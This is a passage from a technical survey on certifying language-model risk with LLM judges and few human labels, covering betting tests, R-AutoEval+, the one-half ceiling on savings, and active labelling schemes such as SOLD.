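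For losses of 0 or 1, Einbinder and colleagues offer an alternative that avoids the wider range. A model's risk is at most the judge's average loss plus the probability that the judge misses a failure. Both are proportions, so the team can calculate an exact binomial upper bound for each, dividing δ between them, and pass the model if the bounds add up to less than α. In a test on ImageNet photographs, this method did better than betting on corrected losses when human labels were few, but betting did better as the number of labels grew. The test suited the binomial method because the machine-made labels never produced a false alarm. In the toy case, the 90% judge flags 18% of the answers and misses failures on another 1%. The bounds therefore add up to about 0.19 or more, and the model can't be expected to pass a limit of 0.12 however many labels the team buys.

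### What a weak judge costs

Park and colleagues illustrate the problem with the three judges of the toy case, where the true risk is 0.10. They set the target at 0.12 and use ten judge-only answers per human label. As in PPI++, the team can scale the judge's part of the observation by a reliance weight ρ:

qᵢ(ρ) = ℓᵢ + ρ · (f̄′ᵢ − fᵢ).

This observation has an average of R at every fixed weight, and a variance of

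Var(ℓ) − 2ρ · Cov(ℓ, f) + ρ² · Var(f) · (1 + 1/r).

It ranges from −ρ to 1 + ρ, so the cap on the bet is 1/(1 + ρ − α). A smaller weight ρ therefore raises the cap, and it also limits the noise. The table below shows the variance with full reliance (ρ = 1) and at the weight that minimizes it. It also shows how many human labels each variance requires for δ = 0.10, calculated first with the rough formula for betting tests and then with the exact growth rate at the best bet the cap allows.

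| Agreement with the human loss | Weight ρ | Variance | Labels needed, rough formula | Labels needed, exact growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 0.090 | 1,040 | 1,160 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.020 | 230 | 290 |
| 99% | 0.83 | 0.017 | 200 | 260 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.108 | 1,250 | 1,180 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.058 | 670 | 710 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.265 | 3,050 | 3,020 |
| 70% | 0.15 | 0.085 | 980 | 1,080 |

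If the team relies fully on the 70% judge, it needs 2.6 times as many human labels as it would with no judge. Relying fully on the 90% judge saves no labels, and more judge scores wouldn't help, because the gap between that judge's scores and the human loss varies more than the human loss itself. Giving the 90% judge a weight of 0.44 instead saves almost 40% of the labels.

For the 99% judge, the rough formula overstates the savings. It assumes a bet of 1.0 at full reliance and 1.2 at the best weight, but the bets are capped at 0.53 and 0.58. With these caps, the best weight cuts the labels by a factor of about 4.5, not the 5.3 the formula predicts. Einbinder and colleagues use a stricter cap of 1/3 because they build confidence bounds and want one cap that is safe for every candidate risk. With that cap and full reliance, the 99% judge would need about 410 labels instead of 290.

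For the 90% judge at full reliance, the rough formula errs in the opposite direction, because favorable and unfavorable surprises both increase variance. This judge's most common mistake is a false alarm, which produces a large negative observation and a large gain. Missed failures produce large losses, but they are rare.

### Why not estimate the weight first?

The team doesn't know the best weight in advance. It can't estimate the weight from the human labels and then bet on those same labels, because each observation would depend on labels that arrive later, which the betting method doesn't allow. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the weight to 1 by default when they want a finite-sample guarantee.

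On the ImageNet task, they also tried setting aside 200 of the 2,000 human labels to estimate the weight and using the other 1,800 for the bound. This helped when the machine-made labels were less accurate. When they were accurate, it did slightly worse than full reliance, because the best weight was already close to 1 and estimating it brought no benefit. Such a split would be even harder to justify for a team with 150 labels in total.

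A third possibility is to recompute the weight before each new label, using only the labels already seen. This keeps the guarantee because the weight, like the bet, is fixed before the next label arrives. But the early weights are estimated from only a few labels, and a bad one can lose wealth that later bets have to win back.

### R-AutoEval+

Park and colleagues' method, R-AutoEval+, avoids committing to any one estimate by running several betting tests side by side, each with its own fixed weight, and moving money towards those that are winning. In their conference slides, they compare this to a gambler who splits a stake among several casinos and, after each round, puts more into the ones that have paid well.

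Before seeing any labels, the team picks S weights from ρ₁ = 0 to ρ_S = 1. In the experiments on language models there are ten, evenly spaced. Each weight has a process of its own with a starting wealth of 1, and Eₛ(i) is the wealth of process s after i labels. The total wealth W also starts at 1. For each new human label i, the team does the following:

1. It divides the total wealth among the processes in proportion to their success so far. With equal starting shares, process s receives the share wₛ(i) = Eₛ(i−1) / Σₜ Eₜ(i−1), where the sum runs over all S processes.
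2. It computes S observations from the one human label, the judge's loss on the same answer and the judge's average on the block: qₛ = ℓᵢ + ρₛ · (f̄′ᵢ − fᵢ).
3. It calculates each process's multiplier, mₛ(i) = 1 − λₛ(qₛ − α), using a bet that the process fixed beforehand. Each Eₛ grows by its own multiplier, and the total grows by the weighted average Σₛ wₛ(i) · mₛ(i).
4. It passes the model if the total has reached 1/δ. Otherwise each process chooses its next bet from its own past observations, and the team moves on to the next label.

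The extra processes need no additional human labels or judge scores, only arithmetic. If every weight is 0, the procedure is the human-only betting test, which Park and colleagues call R-Eval, and if every weight is 1 it is R-AutoEval. (One sentence in the paper has a weight of 0 recovering AutoEval, the plain average of judge scores. This is a slip. Setting ρ = 0 in the formula removes the judge entirely, and the paper's appendix describes the case correctly.)

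R-AutoEval+ also applies outside language models. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026), a monograph on choosing a trained model's settings, illustrates it with the scheduling of wireless transmissions.

### Why moving the money is safe

Shifting wealth towards the winners looks like the kind of hindsight that ruins a guarantee. A short calculation shows that it isn't. Substituting the shares into the growth of the total gives

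W(i) / W(i−1) = Σₛ Eₛ(i−1) · mₛ(i) / Σₛ Eₛ(i−1) = Σₛ Eₛ(i) / Σₛ Eₛ(i−1).

The numerator for one label is the denominator for the next. When the team multiplies these ratios together, everything cancels except the last numerator and the first denominator, which is S. So

W(n) = (1/S) · Σₛ Eₛ(n).

The total is the average of the separate wealths, as if the stake had been split equally between the processes at the start and never moved. Suppose there are two processes whose wealths after one label are 1.2 and 0.8. The total is 1.0, and the shares for the next label are 60% and 40%. If the next multipliers are 1.1 and 0.9, the total becomes 0.6 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.02. The separate wealths are now 1.32 and 0.72, and their average is also 1.02.

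Averaging the processes keeps the test valid. When the model should fail the evaluation, each process has an expected wealth of at most 1, so their average does too. The processes can share the same labels because expected values add even when the terms depend on one another. The argument also holds from one label to the next, so Ville's inequality applies and the team may check after every label. The same reasoning covers unequal starting shares, which make the total a weighted average.

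The formula also limits what the team can lose by not knowing the best weight. An average of S nonnegative numbers is at least 1/S of the largest, so

log W(n) ≥ log(maxₛ Eₛ(n)) − log S.

For any number of labels, the total is at most log S below the best process on a log scale, where S is the number of weights. With ten weights, that gap is at most 2.3. A simpler method would run ten separate tests and pass the model if any one test passed it. To keep the overall chance of a false pass at δ, each test would have to reach 10/δ. R-AutoEval+ never passes a model later than that method would, and it often passes it earlier because the other processes also contribute to the average.

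In Park and colleagues' example, with 100 weights instead of ten, the shares concentrated around a weight of 0.9 for the 99% judge, 0.5 for the 90% judge and 0 for the 70% judge. These weights are close to the minimum-variance weights in the table, but not identical. For the 90% judge, the growth rate peaks at about 0.5, slightly above the minimum-variance weight. For the 70% judge, a small positive weight is best, but after 1,000 labels the process using it would typically be only about 13% ahead of the human-only process, too small a gap to shift the shares noticeably toward it.

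### Does it need fewer labels?

Park and colleagues claim that R-AutoEval+ is at least as efficient as both the human-only test and R-AutoEval. The theorem behind this concerns very small values of δ. If gₛ is the best growth rate available to process s, then as δ approaches 0,

(expected number of labels) / log(1/δ)

has a limit of at most 1/gₛ for the best of the S weights. Waudby-Smith and colleagues had proved the corresponding result for a single process. The extension works because log S is a constant. As δ shrinks, the log wealth needed for a pass grows without bound, and a fixed handicap becomes a negligible part of it. The theorem also requires a betting rule that learns the best constant bet in the long run, such as the universal portfolio.

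Simulations of the same example, averaged over 100 runs with ten weights, showed that R-AutoEval+ can need fewer labels than either of the other two tests. When Park and colleagues replaced the universal portfolio with the faster rule of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, the shares were less concentrated on the best weight, but R-AutoEval+ still outperformed the other tests by a substantial margin.

At the values of δ that teams use, the handicap isn't negligible. With δ = 0.10, a process must reach a wealth of 10 to pass on its own. In the worst case, the best of ten processes must reach 100 before the average reaches 10, which takes twice the log wealth. With δ = 0.001 it must reach 10,000 instead of 1,000, which is only a third more. Dividing these log wealths by the growth rates gives the most labels that R-AutoEval+ should need on average, if each process bets close to its best constant bet:

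| Agreement with the human loss | δ = 0.10 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only test, for comparison | 1,160 | 3,470 |
| 99%, at worst | 510 | 1,020 |
| 90%, at worst | 1,420 | 2,840 |
| 70%, at worst | 2,180 | 4,350 |

The bound guarantees a saving with the 99% judge at either value of δ. With the 90% judge, it guarantees one only when δ is below about 0.025, and with the 70% judge, only when δ is below about 10⁻¹⁶. Park and colleagues' proof contains its own bound for any δ, but it is even looser, at 2,800 labels or more for the 90% judge at δ = 0.10.

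Searching for the best weight typically loses much less than the worst case, because weights close to the best one also do well. After 1,160 labels, the human-only process typically reaches 10. If every process grew at its average rate, the ten processes with the 90% judge would by then have values between about 10 and 42, averaging about 25, so R-AutoEval+ would already have passed the model. With the 70% judge, they would have values between about 2 and 12, averaging about 7, and R-AutoEval+ would still need more labels. The best of these is only 15% ahead of the human-only process, which is less than the search loses.

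Learning the bets also reduces each process's log-wealth. By the regret bound for the universal portfolio, this reduction can exceed log 10 over a thousand labels. But the human-only test has to learn its bet too, so this does little to change the comparison.

### Is this a free lunch after all?

Mani and colleagues proved that PPI++ does worse than human labels alone when the judge is too weak for the size of the sample. In their slides, Park and colleagues cite them for the broader claim that combining a finite-sample guarantee with an efficiency gain "was believed to be impossible".

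Like PPI++, R-AutoEval+ has to learn the judge's quality from the human labels. In PPI++ this adds variance, which shrinks relative to the total as n grows. In R-AutoEval+ it reduces log-wealth by at most log S, which shrinks relative to log(1/δ) as δ gets smaller, and a smaller δ also requires more labels. Both efficiency results are therefore asymptotic. R-AutoEval+ adds a limit on false passes that holds at every n and every δ, whether or not the judge turns out to be useful.

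If the judge guesses at random, every positive weight adds only noise, so the human-only process grows fastest. The total wealth is eventually about a tenth of the human-only wealth, and the test needs about 1,160 more labels than the human-only test in this example. This surplus remains however small δ becomes, although its share of all the labels needed shrinks toward zero. Park and colleagues' informal summary, that R-AutoEval+ needs no more labels than either rival once δ is small enough, is therefore too strong when the judge is useless. They do list the need for a sufficiently small δ among the method's limitations, along with the need to fix the set of weights in advance.

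A team can choose how much to risk on the judge being good. Using fewer weights reduces the worst-case handicap but can lower the average when the judge is good. With only the weights 0, 0.5 and 1, the average for the 90% judge after 1,160 labels would be about 21 instead of 25, because fewer processes lie close to the best weight. Unequal starting shares protect more directly against a weak judge. If the team gives half of the starting wealth to the human-only process and splits the rest equally among the other nine, the total can never fall below half of the human-only wealth. At δ = 0.10, the human-only process then has to reach at most 20 instead of 100. After 1,160 labels, the typical total would rise from about 7 to 8 with the 70% judge and fall from about 25 to 18 with the 90% judge. The team must set these shares before it sees the first label.

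## How many human labels does a judge save?

In the toy case, the saving at the best weight ranged from 7% of the human labels with the 70% judge to 78% with the 99% judge. A team with a real judge doesn't know where in that range its saving will fall. Experiments on real models give some idea, and so does a theorem that caps the saving when the judge is no better than the model it grades.

### Choosing a compressed model

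Park and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the MX format, in which blocks of numbers share a scale. They tested the 48 versions allowed by the settings they varied, from largest to smallest, and recorded the smallest version that passed. This fixed order keeps the overall chance of a false pass at δ. Both α and δ were 0.1. They used 100 to 300 human labels, with three judge-only questions for each human label, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

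The judge was the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and they varied its quality by running it with 16, 6 or 4 bits per number on average. At 16 and 6 bits, adaptive weighting selected smaller models than either the human-only betting test or full reliance on the judge. At 4 bits, the judge was poor, and adaptive weighting selected models about the same size as those the human-only test selected. The average performance drop stayed within the 10% limit for all three methods, whereas selection by plain averages of human or judge losses had accepted versions that exceeded it. The pattern was the same on CoQA, the set of questions about passages, and with Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's faster betting rule.

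An average drop below 10% doesn't show that false passes stayed below δ, because the average can be low even if a few selections were bad. The evidence for that limit is the proof. The experiments show that the guarantee leaves enough power to be useful at these sample sizes. They also measure the benefit as a smaller model at the same number of labels. That matters to a team deploying a model, but it doesn't convert directly into a number of labels saved.

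The "human" labels in these tests are the existing reference answers from TriviaQA and CoQA, and the evaluation methods used only some of them. This makes it easy to repeat an experiment hundreds of times and check the outcome, but it leaves out the mistakes and disagreements of professional expert labellers.

The human-only baseline could also need fewer labels than it seems to. If the original and the compressed model give the same answer, the compressed model has lost no accuracy on that question, whatever the right answer is. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses this fact to skip labels when comparing two versions of a model. Suppose the two versions agree on 80% of 150 questions. A human then has to answer only the other 30, so a judge can save at most 30 labels.

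### Choosing a prompt

In the next experiment, Park and colleagues kept the 8-billion-parameter model fixed and looked for the shortest prompt template whose error rate was within a target. They chose from 25 templates that the 70-billion-parameter model had written for Instruction Induction, a collection of small tasks that a model must infer or follow from an instruction. They used 200 human labels and, for each one, nine more examples labeled only by the judge. They varied the judge's quality by showing it between one and seven worked examples.

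Adaptive weighting selected shorter templates than both rivals, however many examples the judge saw. All three methods met the accuracy target on average.

Testing 25 templates required a stricter limit for each one, so the team divided δ by 25, which raised the wealth needed from 10 to 250. The higher threshold suits adaptive weighting because its worst-case handicap with ten weights doubles the log wealth needed to reach 10 but adds only about 40% to the log wealth needed to reach 250.

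Two details of the set-up limit what we can conclude about reliability. The target error rate for each task depended on the results, because it was set to the lowest rate at which full reliance on the strongest judge could pass at least one template. When no template passed, the procedure used the longest one, which had no guarantee. Neither detail obviously favors adaptive weighting, so the comparison between methods still seems fair.

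### Choosing a reasoning budget

The published version of the paper adds an experiment on how long a model should reason before it answers. Longer reasoning costs more tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so the aim is to find the cheapest budget that keeps the risk within 0.1. The task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A third-party summary of the experiments by Park and colleagues lists the average number of tokens used at the selected budget:

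| Judge | Judge's accuracy | Human labels only | Full reliance | Adaptive weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93% | 983 | 884 | 856 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89% | 983 | 854 | 847 |
| BitNet | 35% | 983 | 950 | 942 |

Adaptive weighting cut the tokens by 13–14% with the two good judges and by 4% with BitNet. Most of this gain came from using a judge at all. With only two weights, 0 and 1, the average was 872 tokens, and going from five weights to 20 made almost no difference. The summary reports that reordering the labels changed adaptive weighting's result by about 7%, so I would not read much into the 1% gap between GPT-4.1 and Llama.

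In the BitNet row, full reliance on the judge is not harmful, even though the judge is wrong on 65% of the problems. The way the loss is defined may explain this. Suppose a failure is a problem that the model solves with its full budget but not with the smaller one. A wrong reference answer then usually matches neither response, so the judge gives a loss of 0, which is correct for most problems. With a true risk of 0.10 and references that are right 35% of the time, the judge would catch 35% of the failures and raise no false alarms. The gap between the human loss and the judge's loss would have a variance of 0.061, against 0.090 for the human loss alone, so even full reliance would help.

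This fails if the judge makes the same mistakes as the tested model. Its wrong reference can then match one response and not the other, which creates a false alarm. In the same experiment, relying fully on Qwen3-32B, a judge from the tested model's family, used 24 more tokens than the human-only test, even though this judge was nominally more accurate. The summary attributes the result to preference leakage, a judge's tendency to favor models related to it.

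### Why a judge that is no better than the model saves at most half

In all these experiments except the one with BitNet, the judge was probably much stronger than the model under test. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting its scores with human labels saves at most half of the labels that would otherwise be needed.

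For losses of 0 or 1, the variance formula for PPI++ leads to the same limit in a few steps. Let q be the share of answers that the judge flags, and B the share that it flags and that really are failures. The judge is wrong about the missed failures, R − B, and the false alarms, q − B, so its error rate is R + q − 2B. The model's own error rate is R. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, then

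R + q − 2B ≥ R, and so B ≤ q/2.

At least half of the judge's flags are therefore false alarms. The judge also can't catch more failures than there are, so B ≤ R. The covariance between the two losses is B − Rq, and the two limits on B give

Cov(ℓ, f) ≤ q(½ − R) and Cov(ℓ, f) ≤ R(1 − q).

Multiplying these limits, and dividing by the two variances R(1 − R) and q(1 − q), bounds the squared correlation:

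c² ≤ (½ − R) / (1 − R) < ½.

With unlimited judge scores, the team needs a fraction 1 − c² of the labels it would need without a judge, so it still needs more than half. The 90% judge in the toy case is exactly on the boundary, because the model is also 90% accurate and half of the judge's flags are false alarms. Its squared correlation, c², can be at most 0.44 and is actually 0.39.

A judge that approves every answer is exactly as accurate as the model it evaluates, which makes the ceiling less surprising. A less accurate judge may still provide information, but that information has to come from its flags, at least half of which are wrong.

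### What the ceiling assumes

In this argument, accuracy means the accuracy of the judge's verdicts, which can differ from its accuracy at answering the questions. On yes-or-no questions, the two are equal for a judge that writes reference answers. On open questions, a judge can get the answer wrong and still correctly mark a different wrong answer as wrong. Suppose the judge and the model have the same error rate R at answering, make their mistakes independently and never give the same wrong answer. The squared correlation is then (1 − R)/(2 − R), which is still below one half.

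The short proof also assumes a positive correlation. A judge that was always wrong would be perfectly informative, because the team could reverse every verdict, but no real judge is always wrong. Using well-calibrated probabilities instead of verdicts doesn't raise the ceiling if no cut-off on those probabilities would make the judge more accurate than the model. The judge then never gives any answer more than a 50% chance of failure, and the same bound on c² follows.

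Finally, the proof takes the human-labelled answers to be a random sample. A team that chooses which answers to label can do better.

Savings in practice are usually below the theoretical limit. Dorner and colleagues found "even more modest" savings than this limit in their own tests. Boyeau and colleagues' results on Chatbot Arena fit this pattern. They measured a 20–25% larger effective sample size, which means saving 17–20% of the labels.

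### Strong models are the hard case

A judge that is more accurate than the model can save much more than half. The table takes a judge that is right on 95% of good answers and 95% of failures, and has it grade models of different quality, with unlimited judge scores:

| Model's true risk | Squared correlation | Human labels saved, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.20 | 0.73 | 73% |
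| 0.10 | 0.61 | 61% |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 45% |
| 0.02 | 0.25 | 25% |

The judge is equally good in every row, but as failures become rarer, false alarms make up more of its flags. About 93% of its flags are right at a risk of 0.40, but only 28% at 0.02.

The newest models present both difficulties. They fail less often on a given task, and there may be no judge more accurate than they are. Using the new model as its own judge doesn't help much, because if it writes its own reference answers, it will mostly repeat its earlier answers and approve them.

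An evaluator can get around this when checking an answer is easier than producing one, for example by giving the judge a reference answer. But if a person has to write that reference for each new question, the team is still doing the human labeling it was trying to avoid.

Comparing two versions of one model is also easier, because the judge needs to detect only a difference between them. If the true risk is 0.10 and the judge's reference answers are right 80% of the time, with wrong references that match neither version, the judge misses a fifth of the failures and raises no false alarms. It therefore disagrees with the human loss on only 2% of questions, and its squared correlation with that loss is 0.78. The experiments on compressed models were therefore a favorable case, and a team that wants the absolute error rate of a new frontier model should expect to save fewer labels.

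### How good are current judges?

*Reliability without Validity* (June 2026), a comparison of 21 judges, gives a rough idea of the savings available now. It reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge on MT-Bench, where each label is a win for one answer or a tie. It matched 84.9% of the labels, but its kappa was only 0.51.

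With two labels, kappa equals the correlation if one rater uses each label as often as the other does. If we treat the kappa of 0.51 as a correlation, its square is 0.26, so the judge would save about a quarter of the human labels. With three possible labels, this is only a guide.

Judges did better on RewardBench, where they pick the better of two answers. The gap between raw agreement and kappa averaged 10.4 percentage points. If chance agreement on such pairs is 50%, raw agreement was about 90% and kappa was 0.79, which could save over 60% of the labels. On JudgeBench, whose pairs differ in correctness, the gap averaged 23.7 points. Under the same assumption, kappa was about 0.53 and the saving would be under 30%.

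The number of human labels a judge saves depends as much on the quality being judged as on the benchmark. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and LLMs, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. The same judge could therefore replace most human reviews on one dimension and hardly any on another.

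### Planning the number of human reviews

Kim turns the squared correlation into a plan. The team first works out n*, the number of labels it would need with no judge. It then chooses T, the total number of answers that the judge will score, including those that humans also review. In the case where humans review a random subset, solving Kim's variance equation for the number of human reviews gives

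n = n*(1 − c²) / (1 − c² · n*/T).

This is the formula for the PPI++ variance at the best weight, rearranged. As T grows, n falls towards n*(1 − c²), and more judge scores cannot take it below that.

Kim's example has n* = 200, c² = 0.70 and T = 2,000. The numerator is 200 × 0.30 = 60 and the denominator is 1 − 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.93, so the team needs 65 human reviews. If it can afford 100 reviews, 400 judge scores are enough. Other judges give these numbers for the same n*:

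| Squared correlation | Reviews needed with 400 judge scores | Reviews needed with 2,000 judge scores | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 190 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.25 | 172 | 154 | 150 |
| 0.40 | 150 | 125 | 120 |
| 0.70 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.90 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

Collecting more judge scores is worthwhile mainly when the judge is good. With a squared correlation of 0.10, collecting five times as many scores saves only 8 human reviews.

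The same steps work for a pass decision. Suppose the target is 0.10, δ is 0.10, and the team wants an 80% chance of passing a model whose true risk is 0.05. By the normal approximation, the team needs about 129 labels without a judge. The 95% judge has a squared correlation of 0.45 at this risk, so with 1,000 judge scores the team needs about 76 labels. With the 90% judge, whose squared correlation is 0.25, it needs about 100.

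These numbers depend on a correlation that the team has to estimate from a pilot study. Kim warns that if the pilot overestimates it, the team will collect too few human reviews. In the example with 65 reviews, if the true squared correlation were 0.50 instead of 0.70, the estimate would be only as precise as one from 126 human labels, not 200. A small pilot can easily be that far off. With 30 labelled answers and an observed value of 0.70, a standard 95% interval for the squared correlation runs from about 0.47, where the team would need 112 reviews, to 0.85, where it would need 34. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value or trying several. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* gives a bound on how many human annotations a pilot needs to measure a judge's agreement with people.

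Kim's formula concerns the precision of an estimate, so it leaves out the extra labels a betting test needs for its finite-sample guarantee and for learning the weight. A team planning to use adaptive weighting can simulate the whole test with a plausible range of judge error rates and choose a number of labels that covers the less favorable results. If that turns out to be too few, the team can collect more, as in any betting test. It can also count the pilot labels, provided it fixed its bets before seeing them.

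## Can the judge choose which answers humans label, and when to stop?

Kim's planning formula and the ceiling on savings both assume that humans label a random sample of answers. But if the judge is almost certainly right about most answers, labeling those answers adds little information. A team can have humans label more of the doubtful answers and still get an unbiased estimate, as long as it picks answers at random with known probabilities.

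### Dividing by the labelling probability

Suppose the judge's loss f is its estimated probability that an answer is a failure. For each answer x, the team sets a labelling probability π(x) and lets a random number decide whether a human sees the answer. The observation is

q = f if no human labels the answer, and
q = f + (ℓ − f)/π(x) if a human does.

Take an answer with f = 0.1 and a labelling probability of 0.25. If the answer is a failure, the observation is 0.1 when no human labels it and 0.1 + 0.9/0.25 = 3.7 when one does, which averages to exactly 1. If the answer is good, the two values are 0.1 and −0.3, which average to 0. The average observation therefore equals R for any judge and any labelling probabilities above zero. Dividing by the labelling probability makes each labelled answer also count for similar answers that no human saw.

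Without the weights, the estimate is biased towards the kinds of answers that humans label most. In tests of *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating a model on a large pool of questions, an unweighted estimate was off by about one percentage point on two benchmarks and two points on a third, and the error persisted as the number of labels grew.

### Prediction-powered e-values

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, apply the same correction to the evaluator's wealth. Let m(ℓ) = 1 − λ(ℓ − α) be the multiplier that a human loss would give. If no human labels the answer, the wealth grows by m(f). If a human does, it grows by

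m(f) + [m(ℓ) − m(f)] / π(x).

This has the same expected value as m(ℓ), so the limit on false passes holds no matter when the team stops. In a test of average loss, the result is the same as betting on q, but the construction works for any e-value that is a product of bounded, positive factors. Csillag and colleagues also use the construction to detect when a monitored model's risk has changed. The team may retrain the judge and revise the labelling probabilities during labelling, as long as it uses only past data.

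The wealth must never become negative. If the human multiplier always lies between a and b, this requires a labelling probability of at least 1 − a/b for every answer. With a target of 0.10 and a bet of 0.5, the multipliers range from 0.55 to 1.05, so every answer needs at least a 48% chance of a human label. Turned around, the condition limits the bet:

λ ≤ π_min / (1 − π_min · α),

where π_min is the lowest labelling probability that any answer can receive. At 5%, the largest bet is about 0.05. If every answer has the same 5% chance, this costs little, because the team places about 20 bets for each label it buys. Unequal probabilities cause more trouble, because the most rarely labelled answers limit the bets on all the others.

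### Why labelling the doubtful answers can backfire

Let σ(x) be the standard deviation of the human loss given everything the team knows about an answer before labelling it. When f is the best prediction from that information, the part of the variance that depends on the labelling rule is the average of σ(x)²/π(x). For a fixed labelling budget, that part is smallest when π(x) is proportional to σ(x). Statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. If the judge's probabilities are right, σ is 0.5 for an answer with a 50% chance of failure and 0.1 for one with a 1% chance, so the rule labels the doubtful answer five times as often.

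*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the gain of Neyman allocation over uniform labelling as Var(σ)/b, where b is the share of answers that humans label, assuming no labelling probability hits its upper or lower limit. If half of the answers have a 50% chance of failure and half a 1% chance, Neyman allocation cuts the part of the variance that depends on which answers humans label by 31%. If the chances are 50% and 20%, the cut is only 1%. The rule is worthwhile only when the judge is much surer about some answers than about others.

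A smaller variance doesn't always help a betting test. Suppose the judge confidently approves an answer that has only a small chance of being labelled, and a human then finds that it is a failure. Dividing by that small probability turns this one label into a very large loss. The evaluator has to keep every bet small enough to withstand such a loss, even if it never happens. Confident rejections don't cause this problem, because the wealth jumps up when one turns out to be mistaken.

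Zhou and colleagues study this problem for a team that has updated a model and wants to know whether its accuracy has changed. The outcome Y for a prompt is 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. Its average, θ, is the change in accuracy. High outcomes are good here, so the evaluator bets that θ is above a tolerance τ. The judge gives a probability for each outcome, which together imply an average outcome m(x). The team draws one prompt at a time for a human to label, and the observation is

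Z = μ + (Y − m(x)) / v(x),

where μ is the average of m over all the prompts and v(x) is how often the rule draws this prompt compared with uniform drawing.

Their example has two prompts. On one, the judge is 99% sure that only the new version is right and gives 0.5% to each of the other outcomes, so its prediction is 0.985, with a standard deviation of 0.157. On the other, it gives each version a 40% chance of being the only one that is right, so its prediction is 0, with a standard deviation of 0.894. Neyman allocation therefore draws the sure prompt about a sixth as often as the unsure one. But an outcome of −1, where only the old version is right, would fall 1.985 below the prediction on the sure prompt and only 1 below it on the unsure one. How much each prompt restricts the bet depends on this shortfall divided by the prompt's labelling rate. The sure prompt therefore restricts the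 bet about eleven times as much as the unsure one, because of an outcome to which the judge gives a probability of only 0.5%.

To see what this costs, imagine a large pool in which half of the prompts are of each kind, the judge's probabilities are correct and the tolerance is 0.05:

| Labelling rule | Rate for sure prompts (uniform = 1) | Variance of one observation | Largest safe bet | Best growth rate per draw |
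|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman allocation | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.063 |
| Uniform | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.183 |
| Fastest growth | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.185 |

Neyman allocation has the smallest variance but needs about three times as many draws as uniform labelling. The best rule draws prompts the judge scores with high confidence slightly more often than those it scores with low confidence.

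The example exaggerates the problem, because the accuracy gain, 0.49, is far above the tolerance and so the best bet is large. When the gain is close to the tolerance, the best bet is small anyway. For these prompts, the limit on the bet has no effect when the gain exceeds the tolerance by less than about 0.04. Zhou and colleagues prove that as the bet shrinks, the best rule approaches Neyman allocation, provided the judge isn't certain about any prompt that needs a label. But a more confident judge makes Neyman allocation riskier, because the possible shortfall stays large while the labelling rate falls towards zero.

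### SOLD's remedy

Zhou and colleagues call their method SOLD, for Sequential Decisions with Optimal Labelling Designs. It sets a minimum rate for drawing each prompt, proportional to how far the outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. This minimum rises with the size of the bet. SOLD puts any labelling effort above the minimum into the prompts where it raises the growth rate most.

After each new label, SOLD recalculates the rates and the bet from the judge's probabilities and the labels so far. It also makes some draws uniformly at random, so that it can find prompts where the judge is confidently wrong, and the share of these draws shrinks over time. If it draws the same prompt again, it reuses the label. As the allowed error probability δ approaches zero, no other test that bets on these corrected observations and almost always reaches the right decision needs fewer draws on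 average.

The team wants to know whether the update improved accuracy (θ > τ), worsened it (θ < −τ) or made a negligible difference. SOLD runs four one-sided betting tests on the same draws. One test can show an improvement and another a decline. The third can rule out a change of τ or more, and the fourth a change of −τ or less. Both of these must succeed to show that the change is negligible. Each test must reach a wealth of 2/δ instead of 1/δ, which limits its probability of a false success to δ/2. Whatever the true change, a wrong decision requires a false success in at least one of two tests, so its probability is at most δ.

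SOLD skips prompts where both versions give the same final answer. If humans have labelled all the others and no test has succeeded, the team knows θ exactly and can decide from its value. The decision therefore concerns accuracy on this set of prompts, not the risk over a wider population.

### How many labels does choosing save?

Zhou and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, to test SOLD on four model updates, including from the 7 to the 13 billion parameter Llama-2 and from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1. The answer key stood in for human experts, and the tolerance was 0.02 or 0.10. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned a probability to each answer option without seeing the key. On questions that only one version got right, the judge favored that version about 98% of the time.

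The table shows how many labels other methods needed compared with SOLD. The right-hand column gives the average over 40 simulated settings in which the judge's probabilities were correct.

| Method | MMLU-Pro | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform labelling with the judge's correction | 1.36 | 1.16 |
| Half Neyman allocation, half uniform | 1.82 | 1.64 |
| Uniform labelling without a judge | 5.41 | 2.45 |
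| Neyman allocation | 9.47 | 6.49 |

Going by these averages, the judge's correction reduced the labels needed on MMLU-Pro by about three quarters, and choosing the prompts removed about a quarter of the rest. The judge was much stronger than the models it compared, so the one-half ceiling on savings didn't apply. Neyman allocation was worse than having no judge, and in the simulations it did worse as the judge got better. In the hardest simulated case, raising the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 99.9% increased the labels Neyman allocation needed from 1,426 to 2,743.

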